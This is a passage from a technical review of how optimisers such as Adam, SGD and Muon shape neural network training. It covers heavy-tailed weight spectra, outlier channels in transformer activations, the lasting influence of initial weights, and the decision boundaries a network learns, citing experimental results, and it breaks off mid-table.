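At η = 0.01, no spike was visible after the first step, as the rank-one calculation predicts. The step moves each weight by about 3% of a standard deviation, which is right at the threshold for a spike. A tail still appeared eventually, so an immediate spike speeds up the tail's formation but isn't necessary for it.

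Kothapalli and colleagues also trained VGG11 and ResNet-18 on small images, using full-batch Adam with η = 0.01. Some layers had heavy-tailed spectra after ten steps. Heavy tails can therefore appear without mini-batch noise in both the small network and these deeper ones, though the noise may still contribute in ordinary training.

Zongmin Liu, one of the team, then measured how the onset depends on the first step. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, used a similar network with 200, 500 or 1,000 inputs and completed 330 full-batch runs. The first-step gap is the distance between the largest eigenvalue and the Marchenko-Pastur edge after one update. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the spectrum passes several tests for a heavy tail, which together exclude a lone spike. Among the Adam runs that reached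 it, the best fit was

onset step ∝ gap^(−0.63) × (number of inputs)^0.77

Doubling the gap therefore cuts the time to onset by about 35%, while doubling the number of inputs lengthens it by about 70%. The fit leaves about a third of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.68). Many runs with small gaps ended before onset. Leaving them out would bias the fit towards fast runs, so Liu also fitted a model that includes them as runs that had not yet reached onset. This model also worked better when it included the number of inputs.

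The law did less well outside the network it was fitted to. Liu trained two small classifiers on images of handwritten digits, and at the higher learning rates their spectra met the criterion within 40 steps. But the average first-step gap was zero to three decimal places at every learning rate, and the law predicts that a tail never appears when the gap is zero. These networks must have developed heavy tails in some other way, perhaps through many small steps.

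### What Adam has to do with it

Adam's update rule does not spread a spike into a tail by itself. Liu proved this with a simple counterexample. Suppose the gradient at every step is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, with entries uᵢvⱼ. Adam's average gradient is then a number times uᵢvⱼ, and its average squared gradient is another number times uᵢ²vⱼ². Dividing the first by the square root of the second leaves, apart from ε,

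a number × sign(uᵢ) × sign(vⱼ)

Every update is still rank-one and points along the same pair of directions, so training can change the spike but cannot build a tail around it. A tail can form only if the gradients change direction, which can happen as the network learns and its errors change. Tail formation therefore depends on the data and the network as well as the optimiser.

Liu showed that the onset law follows if Adam's updates spread across the leading singular directions in a suitable way. Measured updates came closer to this pattern than a random-direction baseline did. *A Full Adam Theorem* derives the spreading within an idealised Gaussian model, but it assumes that the edge of the spectrum already follows a power law after the first spike. The theorem therefore shows how Adam passes this power law on to the weights, but not where the power law comes from, and it does not predict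 the measured exponents of 0.63 and 0.77.

Adam and AdamW with weak weight decay reached Liu's onset criterion at similar times. Gradient descent and sign descent did not reach it at any learning rate tested, even when they produced a first-step gap. Adam's running averages, which sign descent lacks, may therefore help spread the spike. Alternatively, Liu's learning rates may not have suited sign descent.

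The result for gradient descent conflicts with that of Kothapalli and colleagues, who found heavy tails after ten steps at η = 2,000. Liu's criterion may be stricter about spectra dominated by one spike, or the learning rates may have had different effects. Until someone applies the same criterion to both sets of runs, it is premature to say that only Adam-like optimisers produce heavy tails.

An earlier comparison shows how much the learning rate matters. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network from identical starting weights until it converged:

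| Optimiser | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk with a spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

Raising SGD's learning rate from 0.1 to 22 created a spike aligned with the direction that the teacher used, and cut the test error by about a third. SGD's noise did not produce a heavy tail even at the higher rate, but Adam did, as did AdaGrad, which also scales each weight's step by its past gradients. The table has only one Adam run, so it does not show what Adam would do with smaller steps.

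Wang and colleagues also proved that, for wide enough networks of this kind, full-batch gradient descent with a small enough learning rate leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged throughout training. The network can still fit its training data perfectly, so a low training loss does not require a heavy-tailed spectrum.

### Do heavier tails mean better generalisation?

Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment suggested that networks with heavier-tailed spectra do better on new data. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* states in its abstract that the correlation between heavy-tailed measures and performance is robust across several lines of evidence. In Wang and colleagues' table, the heavy-tailed network also had the lowest test error.

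Heavier tails go with lower test error only up to a point. Kothapalli and colleagues trained their network for ten Adam steps at learning rates from 0.001 to 3,000, with five runs at each. At learning rates between 0.01 and 1, the power-law exponent lay between 2 and 2.5, and heavier tails went with lower test error. Above 100, the exponent fell below 1.8, but these even heavier tails did not lower test error further. Between 1 and 100, a large spike in the spectrum distorted one common estimate of the exponent, giving values similar to those between 0.01 and 1 even though the spectra were different. Someone who relied on that estimate alone could mistake a badly trained network for a good one.

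Liu also found no steady relationship in the teacher experiments. After refitting the output layer, the test error did not fall consistently as the tails grew heavier, and the heaviest tails were not reliably the best. The two digit classifiers show how easily the answer can depend on the network:

| Learning rate | Exponent, fully connected | Accuracy | Exponent, convolutional | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
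| 0.003 | 4.1 | 91.0% | 6.7 | 91.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 94.9% | 4.9 | 95.0% |
| 0.03 | 2.8 | 95.1% | 3.3 | 95.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 95.3% | 2.5 | 93.7% |

In the fully connected network, accuracy kept rising as the exponent decreased to 2.5. In the convolutional network, accuracy peaked at an exponent of 3.3 and fell at lower exponents. Liu used only two random seeds, so the small differences may be noise.

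In all these experiments, changing the learning rate or batch size changed both the spectrum and how well the network trained. A learning rate that is too low leaves the weights close to random and the network poorly trained. Raising it would then make the tail heavier and improve accuracy, even if the heavier tail had no effect on accuracy. This could explain why the correlation between tail heaviness and accuracy holds over a middle range of learning rates and fails beyond it.

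A heavy-tailed weight spectrum does not guarantee good generalisation. After SGD training, one of Wang and colleagues' networks had such a spectrum but did worse on new data than predicting the average label every time.

They suggest that what matters is whether the directions in the tail match the structure of the task. To test this, they used a teacher that depended on five input directions and compared these with the 100 leading directions of the trained weight matrix. Adam produced a much closer match than gradient descent or SGD, and it also generalised best. The tail's exponent does not measure this match, because it depends only on the sizes of the eigenvalues.

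## Why does Adam produce outlier channels when SGD does not?

Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes because it scales each weight's step separately. This dependence can't be detected from a weight matrix's spectrum, which stays the same when the axes are rotated. In transformers, the effect is easiest to see in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text.

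A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every block uses weight matrices to read the list and add its results to it. Each position in the list is a channel, and the design gives no channel a special role. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to undo the rotation, and get a network that computes the same thing.

A feature (something the model has learned to represent) should therefore point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream with 1,280 channels, a feature of length 36 would change a typical channel by about 1. But in trained language models, a few channels are consistently much larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of 20. These outlier channels make it hard to store activations at low precision (quantisation), because a scale that covers the largest value leaves few distinct levels for the others.

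### Ruling out other causes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier channels in a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels had values beyond ±6.

Another test needs no threshold. If features point in random directions, a token's activations should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has an excess kurtosis of 0. The measured excess kurtosis was far higher. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 0, so the heavy tail came from how the activations lined up with the axes.

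One suspected cause was LayerNorm, a normalisation layer that subtracts the average over the channels and gives each channel its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does neither. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding error also seems an unlikely cause. It depends on how a feature is spread over the channels, but rotating the residual stream of a trained model, and undoing the rotation in the weight matrices, barely changed the loss.

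They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Both matched the original model's loss, and the excess kurtosis of their streams fell to about 0. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared inside the layers, along the axes in which the weights were stored. When each layer had its own rotation, only slight tails remained. The layers therefore seem to produce outliers jointly, by using the same axes.

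Adam was the strongest axis-dependent operation left. Elhage and colleagues named it as the likely cause but did not train a model without it.

### Rotating the axes changes an Adam step

An optimiser is rotationally equivariant if rotating the axes, training and then rotating back gives the same weights as training without the rotation. For example, if two weights have the gradient (1, 0), the same gradient has the coordinates (0.707, 0.707) after a 45-degree rotation.

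| | SGD | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original axes | (−η, 0) | (−η, 0) |
| Step in the rotated axes | (−0.707η, −0.707η) | (−η, −η) |
| The rotated step, turned back | (−η, 0) | (−1.41η, 0) |

SGD takes the same step with or without the rotation, but Adam's step becomes 41% longer. Other angles also change the direction of Adam's step. After a 30-degree rotation, Adam's step in the original coordinates is (−1.37η, −0.37η), which is 15 degrees off the gradient's line.

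Adam produces outlier channels because it squares each gradient entry, as *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains. Squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring, so Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. Momentum doesn't cause this problem, since a sum of rotated gradients is the rotated sum. Muon is also rotation-equivariant, as is Shampoo, which rescales a gradient matrix as a whole, but RMSProp, Lion and sign descent are not. Adam still treats all the axes alike, because reordering them or flipping their signs changes nothing, so which channels become outliers presumably depends on the random starting weights.

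Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the query and key weights in each attention head. Gradient descent kept the two models in each pair effectively identical. Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. The experiment did not measure outlier channels.

Adam's dependence on the axes may still help it train. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam did worse after random rotations of the whole parameter space, but not after rotations confined to each layer's outputs. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) found that even small rotations of the data can reverse Adam's advantage over gradient descent.

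### Training without Adam

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis of the activations quickly passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

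Momentum alone is therefore not the cause. This result comes from one very small model trained on simple text, though Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive. The two runs also took very different numbers of steps to reach equal loss, so they differed in more than Adam's division.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, repeated the comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and more optimisers. They trained the SGD models for eight times as many steps as the others. (They report ordinary kurtosis, from which the table subtracts 3.)

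| Optimiser | Excess kurtosis of activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 137 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 0.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, which divides its updates by the size of past gradients but has no momentum, still produced large outliers. SGD with momentum reached the lowest perplexity with almost no outliers, so a good language model does not need outlier channels.

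Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step and rotates the step back. It keeps Adam's division but applies it along axes unrelated to those of the weights. The division therefore seems to cause outliers only when its axes match the network's.

### The architecture matters too

All five models in that table differed from the standard architecture in two ways. Their normalisation layers used one scale for all channels, and their attention heads could give every token little or no weight. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token.

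OrthoAdam failed without these changes. Excess kurtosis was 320 with ordinary attention and 378 with a separate scale for each channel. In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, switching to OrthoAdam while keeping ordinary attention left the excess kurtosis beyond the first token at about 167. Changing the attention as well lowered it to 3.9. In a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, the combination reduced excess kurtosis from 349 to about 0 at almost the same perplexity.

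*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also found that normalisation layers promote outliers, even without learned scales. The paper's "Outlier Protected" block removes these layers, scales down each block's contribution to the residual stream, and normalises queries and keys to keep attention from concentrating on single tokens.

They combined it with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it derives from the gradients and updates during training. Their kurtosis compares the RMS activations of the channels, and its lowest value is 1, when all channels are equally large. These results are for models with 125 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.001:

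| Transformer block | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| With gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP also lowered the perplexity in all three cases. Making Adam less adaptive by raising ε reduced outliers as well, though less reliably.

He and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models only with AdamW, not with SOAP or Shampoo. Kurtosis passed 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the protected one, although their losses were similar. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also kept the standard model's kurtosis below 10, but it slowed training significantly.

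Adam also produced larger outliers than SGD when both trained a simple image classifier at about the same speed. This makes it less likely that SGD avoids outliers just by learning slowly.

### Muon reduces outliers but does not always prevent them

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that Muon does not prevent outliers by itself, even though it is rotationally equivariant. In Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon.

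As is usual with Muon, they had kept Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. Using Muon for the embeddings as well gave an excess kurtosis of 361. They then returned to Adam for the embeddings and made two changes to the architecture: a single scale in each normalisation layer, and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings that could spread outliers over many channels. Either change alone left the excess kurtosis at 67 or more, but together they brought it down to 0.04. The excess kurtosis also stayed low in a training run of a trillion tokens.

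This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues, who found that per-channel scales did not cause the outliers. The results are compatible if more than one axis-dependent part of training can create outliers. Removing the scales does not reduce outliers while Adam still trains every matrix, and training most of the matrices without Adam reduces them only slightly while the scales and embeddings remain.

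*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, although both are equivariant in theory. He and colleagues, however, had found few outliers with a close relative of Shampoo. One reason for the discrepancy may be that Vlassis and colleagues measured the input to the last linear layer, whereas He and colleagues followed the stream through all the layers and rarely saw the most extreme outliers near the end.

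The same study found that outliers were a poor guide to quantisation damage. Among 760-million-parameter models with the same loss before 4-bit rounding, those trained with Shampoo scored 59.3% afterwards and those trained with Muon scored 50.0%. Errors carried over from earlier layers mattered more than the new error in each layer.

Switching to Muon after pretraining seems to have little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a paper on distillation and fine-tuning, compared Muon with Adam and found that kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and nearly equal on two.

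### The weights behind an outlier channel

All these kurtosis figures describe activations, not weights, but a channel can grow large if the weights that write to it are large. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their GPT-2 models acted on the outlier channels, such as the weights in the attention and feed-forward output matrices that write to them. Adam must therefore have given these weights larger total updates than the others. This could explain some of the isolated extreme weights that Ding found, but Ding did not match them to channels.

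Weight kurtosis is a poor substitute for activation kurtosis. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tracked both in Qwen3-1.7B and in GLA-1.3B, which uses a form of attention without softmax. Weight kurtosis was much steadier in GLA than in Qwen, but activation kurtosis fluctuated about equally in both models.

*S2D* (2026) links activation outliers to very large singular values in the weights and treats the size of these values as an artefact of Adam. Its evidence for Adam's role comes largely from earlier studies of activations. A large singular value can explain why activations are large in some direction, but not why that direction lies along a channel axis.

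### When outliers appear, and the role of the learning rate

Outliers start to form early in training. In the standard transformers that He and colleagues trained, kurtosis usually rose steeply at first. In one variant it peaked within the first 10,000 of 80,000 steps and then fell. In the Outlier Protected block it generally rose slowly throughout training. These studies do not show how much of the growth occurred in the first few thousand steps.

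A higher learning rate makes outliers larger. When He and colleagues lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in a 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis fell and training was no slower. Vlassis and colleagues found that outliers grew with the learning rate under all six optimisers they tested, so the effect does not depend on Adam's division.

He and colleagues suggest a reason. If a step changes an activation x by d, the fourth power of x changes by

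4x³d + 6x²d² + smaller terms

The first term can be positive or negative, but the second is never negative and grows with the square of the learning rate. In runs without momentum, the corresponding second term drove most of the growth in the standard model's fourth moment. A lower learning rate, a larger ε and SOAP all reduced it. With β₁ = 0.9 the first term dominated instead, because momentum makes successive steps similar.

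### Why do features move onto the axes?

This calculation does not explain why a few channels grow larger than the rest. Random changes of equal size in every channel would make the channels more alike, so the changes must be larger or more consistent in channels that are already large.

Another result from He and colleagues narrows the question. With suitable scaling, the activations in a layer satisfy

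kurtosis + correlations between channels = similarity between tokens

Rotating the axes leaves the right-hand side unchanged but shifts the balance between the two terms on the left. The activations of different tokens were even more similar with SOAP and the Shampoo-like optimiser than with Adam, but this similarity appeared as correlations between channels, and kurtosis stayed low. Large shared directions had evidently still formed, but they were spread over many channels. Adam's particular effect may therefore be to align such directions with the axes.

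The mechanism is unknown, and Caples and Neuhaus list it as an open question. The two-weight example suggests that Adam should instead favour features spread over many channels, because its first step is longer along the diagonal than along an axis. With 1,280 equal gradient entries, that step would be about 36 times as long as with a single non-zero entry.

The size of Adam's later steps for each weight depends on how consistent that weight's gradients are. If a channel carries mostly one feature, the weights that write to it might receive more consistent gradients, and Adam would then move those weights further. Testing this would require tracking the gradients of individual channels before the outliers emerge.

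## How long do the starting weights leave a mark?

The random starting weights presumably affect which channels become outliers, so training may not erase every trace of them. Most of the evidence concerns the overall scale and the signs of the starting weights.

### One network, 25 starting scales

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with 6.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They drew the starting weights from the usual Gaussian, with variance 1 divided by the number of inputs, and multiplied them by one of 25 scale factors from 0.1 to 2.5.

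They combined these scales with five optimisers (SGD, SGD with momentum of 0.9, Adam, AdamW and Muon), five batch sizes from 16 to 256 and ten random seeds, giving 6,250 runs. Every run lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. For each run, they measured accuracy on test images using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If training had erased the effect of the starting scale, accuracy would be the same for all 25 values.

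With batches of 128, plain SGD reached 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. It fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every starting scale, so the difference didn't show up in training accuracy. The spread was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so decay can't explain its small spread.

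Momentum helped with small batches but barely with large ones. With batches of 16, it cut SGD's spread from 22.8 points to 10.9. With batches of 128, validation accuracy with momentum still fell from 88.4% at the smallest scale to 63.0% at the largest.

The weights showed the same split. Under SGD, larger starting weights led to larger final weights, while under Adam, AdamW and Muon, the final norms moved towards a common range.

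Networks trained with Adam lost most of their dependence on the starting weights early. With batches of 128, they first fitted 99.5% of the training images after about 16 epochs, or 5,000 steps. At that point, validation accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points between the networks with the smallest and largest starting weights. With SGD, the difference was 22 points at the same training accuracy.

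### Why Adam overwrites the scale

Most of ResNet-9's weights are scale-invariant, so making them 25 times larger mainly affects how fast their direction changes. At the start of training, the largest weights turn 625 times more slowly than the smallest under SGD, but only 25 times more slowly under Adam.

The random-walk estimate for Adam suggests how quickly the difference in size disappears. Take a layer with 1,152 inputs (128 channels and 3-by-3 filters). Its starting RMS weight is 0.003 at the smallest scale and 0.074 at the largest. If the gradients were pure noise, each step would add η² to the mean square:

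| Step | RMS weight from the smallest start | RMS weight from the largest start | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.074 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 0.071 | 0.102 | 1.4 |
| 94,000 (end of training) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.07 |

At this learning rate, SGD does not even out the starting sizes in this way, because longer weight vectors also get smaller updates. The training times are consistent with this. With batches of 128, SGD reached its lowest validation loss after about 15 epochs from the smallest starting weights and 60 from the largest.

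Slow turning may also explain how SGD could fit the training images and still do badly on new ones. A network with this many parameters can fit its examples while its inner layers stay close to their random starting directions, and random features are worse than learned ones at recognising new images. This explanation is a guess, because Das and colleagues did not measure how far the weights turned. The last layer also complicates it, because a classifier normally has no normalisation there, so larger starting weights directly enlarge the outputs.

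### Three clocks

A longer run with SGD did not close the gap. Das and colleagues trained it for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, using five of the scales and one seed. The spread was still 21.9 points with batches of 16 and about 26 with batches of 128.

They argue that epochs are the wrong unit. What counts is how much of a particular effect has built up over training, and each effect has its own clock. For batch size b, and K steps at a constant learning rate η, the clocks are:

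| What erases the start | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise in SGD's steps | Kη²/b |
| Weight decay | Kλη |
| Adam's division | Kη |

The reasoning comes from the two-weight model that Barrett and Dherin also used, whose output is uv. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so its value during training still reflects the starting weights.

Weight decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it multiplies the difference by (1 − ηλ)². After K steps, about e^(−2Kηλ) of the difference remains.

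An SGD step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²e², where e is the error, because the terms linear in η cancel. The part of this change due to mini-batch noise is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size.

Adam multiplies the gradients of the two weights by different amounts, so the terms in η no longer cancel. Suppose u = 2, v = 0.5, the target for uv is 2 and the learning rate η is 0.01. The difference u² − v² starts at 3.75. One SGD step changes it to 3.7496, while a sign step, like Adam's first, changes it to 3.78.

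The sign step moves the difference 80 times as far, but increases it. With a target of 0, it would have reduced the difference to 3.72. So Adam's clock measures how fast the memory can change, but doesn't show that it fades. Das and colleagues make the same reservation about their proof. In their simulation of two weights starting at 1 and 6, full-batch Adam moved the difference from −35 to about −27 and then stalled, because the gradient vanished once the weights fitted the target. With mini-batch noise, the difference went to about zero in a run of up to 200,000 steps.

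Raising the learning rate η tenfold for the same number of steps advances the noise clock a hundredfold and the other two clocks tenfold, whereas training for ten times as many steps advances all three tenfold. SGD would therefore need 30,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 to advance the noise clock as far as 300 epochs at 0.01.

Here are the runs with plain SGD and no weight decay, in order of the noise clock:

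| Batch size | η | Epochs | Noise clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

(The clock values ignore the cosine decay in the 300-epoch runs. Several rows rest on one seed, and the runs in the last row fitted only about 91% of the training images.)

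The spread falls fairly steadily down the table, even though the batch sizes differ. This supports the noise clock reasonably well, at least within one network and one dataset.

The decay clock also predicts the spread well. With batches of 128, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the clock reaches 0.94 and the spread is 17.4 points. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the clock value is the same and the spread is similar, at 18.5 points. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.005, the clock reaches 4.7 and the spread drops to 0.9 points. Weight decay brings the norm to its steady state on the same timescale, so the starting weights should stop mattering once the clock is well past 1.

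The clocks are less useful for comparing optimisers. The noise clock leaves out the size of the gradients, which affects SGD's steps but mostly doesn't affect Adam's, so a value of 5 on one clock need not mean the same as 5 on another. Das and colleagues present the formulas as a way to organise their results and have no theorem for networks like ResNet-9.

### A rate of 0.001 is very small for SGD

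All five optimisers started with a learning rate of 0.001. This is Adam's usual default, but SGD normally trains image classifiers at about 0.1. Even with starting weights at the ordinary scale and batches of 128, SGD reached only 67.5% accuracy on the test images, compared with 87.6% for Adam. Nobody would choose this SGD setting in practice, but Das and colleagues used it deliberately as a diagnostic.

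They also tested a standard SGD recipe, with η = 0.1, momentum of 0.9, λ = 0.0005, random crops and flips of the images, and 200 epochs. With batches of 128, accuracy was 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest starting scales, the only two they compared. Adam, with the same crops and flips, reached 88.5% and 89.0%. So the starting scale affected accuracy no more with well-tuned SGD than with Adam, and SGD was more accurate.

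That recipe has an effective learning rate of 1.0, a thousand times the rate in the plain SGD runs, and adds weight decay. The crops and flips alone only reduced plain SGD's spread from 26.5 points to 18.9. With batches of 16, some of the recipe's runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered, like the GPT-2 runs without warmup that never caught up.

How long the starting weights matter therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just the optimiser. At a learning rate of 0.001 without weight decay, they have a lasting effect under SGD but not under Adam. This does not hold for SGD as people ordinarily use it. In the deeper ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, plain SGD at the low rate often failed to fit even the training images when the starting weights were larger, so the spread in those results reflects failed training as much as a lasting effect of the starting weights.

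### Why most signs change early or never

A single number can describe the scale of a layer, but each weight has its own sign. *Sign Lock-In* starts from the fact that a weight can change sign only by crossing zero. If no step is very long, the weight has to pass through a narrow band around zero to do so.

The theory counts only changes that take a weight from clearly positive to clearly negative or back, and ignores jitter around zero. Let h be the chance that a weight ever enters the narrow band, and g an upper limit on the chance that it returns after leaving. The probability of at least k such changes is then at most

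h gᵏ⁻¹

plus a small allowance for unusually long steps. If h were 0.3 and g were 0.2, at most 30% of weights would change sign once, 6% twice and 1.2% three times.

According to the paper, the theory implies that sign changes are concentrated early in training. This is plausible because fewer weights lie within one step of zero as the weights grow. In a Gaussian layer with standard deviation 0.02, about 4% of the weights lie within 0.001 of zero, so one full Adam step at η = 0.001 can carry them across. Once the RMS weight has grown to 0.07, only about 1% are that close. Learning-rate decay then shortens the steps too. In Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20, sign changes slowed sharply after step 500.

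To measure the changes directly, the researchers trained a 12-block transformer on synthetic text for 5,000 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. The share of weights whose sign differed from their starting sign rose early but typically stayed well below one half, the share expected by chance.

They also trained a two-block transformer on Shakespeare for 2,000 steps with AdamW, at four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Most weights had few or no sign changes, and the share with at least k sign changes fell roughly geometrically as k increased, as the theory predicts. The match is a little surprising at the highest rate because the proof needs steps shorter than those at that rate, where one step can be about as long as the distance from zero at which a weight counts as clearly positive or negative.

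In a further sweep of models from 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters, the estimated h fell by nearly a factor of ten as the models grew. Each model trained for only 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, so this is evidence about early training, not about how many signs a large model keeps through a full run.

The paper also reports that the sign matrices of finished models, including TinyLlama-1.1B and ResNet18, have singular values that closely match those of random matrices of +1s and −1s. Signs inherited from a random start would produce that match, but so would thoroughly scrambled signs. Most of the evidence for inheritance therefore comes from the runs with known starting signs.

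According to *Sign Lock-In*, a constant learning rate, a small batch and a small model all weaken the effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also helped remove the influence of the starting scale under SGD, so both effects depend on some of the same settings.

### A letter that survived 1,000 epochs

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) set some of the starting weights between a network's two 512-unit hidden layers to zero, so that a picture of the weight matrix showed the letter "a". They trained the network to recognise handwritten symbols, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128. After 1,000 epochs, or more than a million steps, the letter was still clearly visible. Networks with and without such marks reached about the same training loss.

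Most weights ended very near their starting values. Those that started large tended to keep their signs and grow in magnitude.

The letter did not survive in a network with 256 units per layer. The loss fell for a while and then suddenly jumped, and the letter faded, changing most at the jump. This never happened in networks with more than about 300 units per layer. Jesus and colleagues concluded that SGD can find good solutions only near its starting point. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only one type of network with one optimiser.

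This experiment is also a problem for the noise clock. With about 150,000 training images, the clock reaches roughly 90, well past the value at which the spread in ResNet-9 had fallen to 8 points. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the gradients become tiny once a network fits its training data, while the clock keeps running. The other likely reason is that a pattern across individual weights is a different statistic from their overall scale.

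The loss in that experiment did not penalise large weights. A weight decay of just 0.0001 would have shrunk whatever remained of the starting weights to less than a ten-thousandth of its size by the end of training, so the letter could have survived only if the gradient updates kept restoring it.

### Scale fades before signs do

A random walk shows how a network can forget its starting scale and still keep most of its signs. Suppose the starting weights are Gaussian and training adds an independent Gaussian movement m times as large. The share of signs that differ from the start is then arctan(m)/π:

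| Movement, relative to the starting weights | RMS weight, relative to the start | Signs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 47% |

When the movement during training is three times as large as the starting weights, it accounts for 90% of the squared norm, yet 60% of the weights still have their starting sign, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

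The 5,000-step transformer run is consistent with this account. At η = 0.0003, a random walk of that length covers about 0.021, so about 26% of weights initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02 would change sign. No special locking mechanism is needed to explain why the share stays well below one half in such a short run.

Longer runs at higher learning rates should erase more of the starting weights. With AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks the starting weights' contribution to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. The noise keeps growing in the meantime, and the random-walk model predicts that 46% of signs will have changed by then. Real gradients can cancel one another and slow this down, as they may have done in Pythia. But Ding found that many of Pythia's final matrices pointed in directions almost unrelated to their starting ones, which for roughly Gaussian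 weights would mean that nearly half the signs had changed. The evidence that language models keep most of their starting signs comes from runs of 1,000 to 12,000 steps at low learning rates, and probably does not apply to every matrix in a full pretraining run.

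## Does the optimiser change what the network learns?

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a network's scale-invariant weights doubles their RMS but does not change its outputs. Different weight statistics alone therefore do not show that networks trained with two optimisers learned different things. To check whether they did, researchers train the networks on data that can be fitted in more than one way, then test them on new examples where the possible solutions give different outputs.

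### How a boundary bends in the first two steps

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on three clusters of points in a plane. Half the points lie around (−0.375, 0) and are labelled −1. The others are labelled +1 and split equally between clusters around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line through zero separates the labels fairly well, but the best boundary bends to the left above and below the horizontal axis.

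The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training changed only the weights going into that layer. Gradient descent produced a straight vertical boundary, so the network classified points by their horizontal coordinate alone. Adam produced a bent boundary that was closer to the best one.

The difference starts with which points each unit responds to. A ReLU unit is active on a point if its weighted sum there is positive, and only those points contribute to its gradient. Suppose each cluster shrinks to a single point, the starting weights are tiny and every active point pulls on the weights with constant strength. Take a unit with a positive output weight that starts out active on the left and upper-right clusters:

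| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
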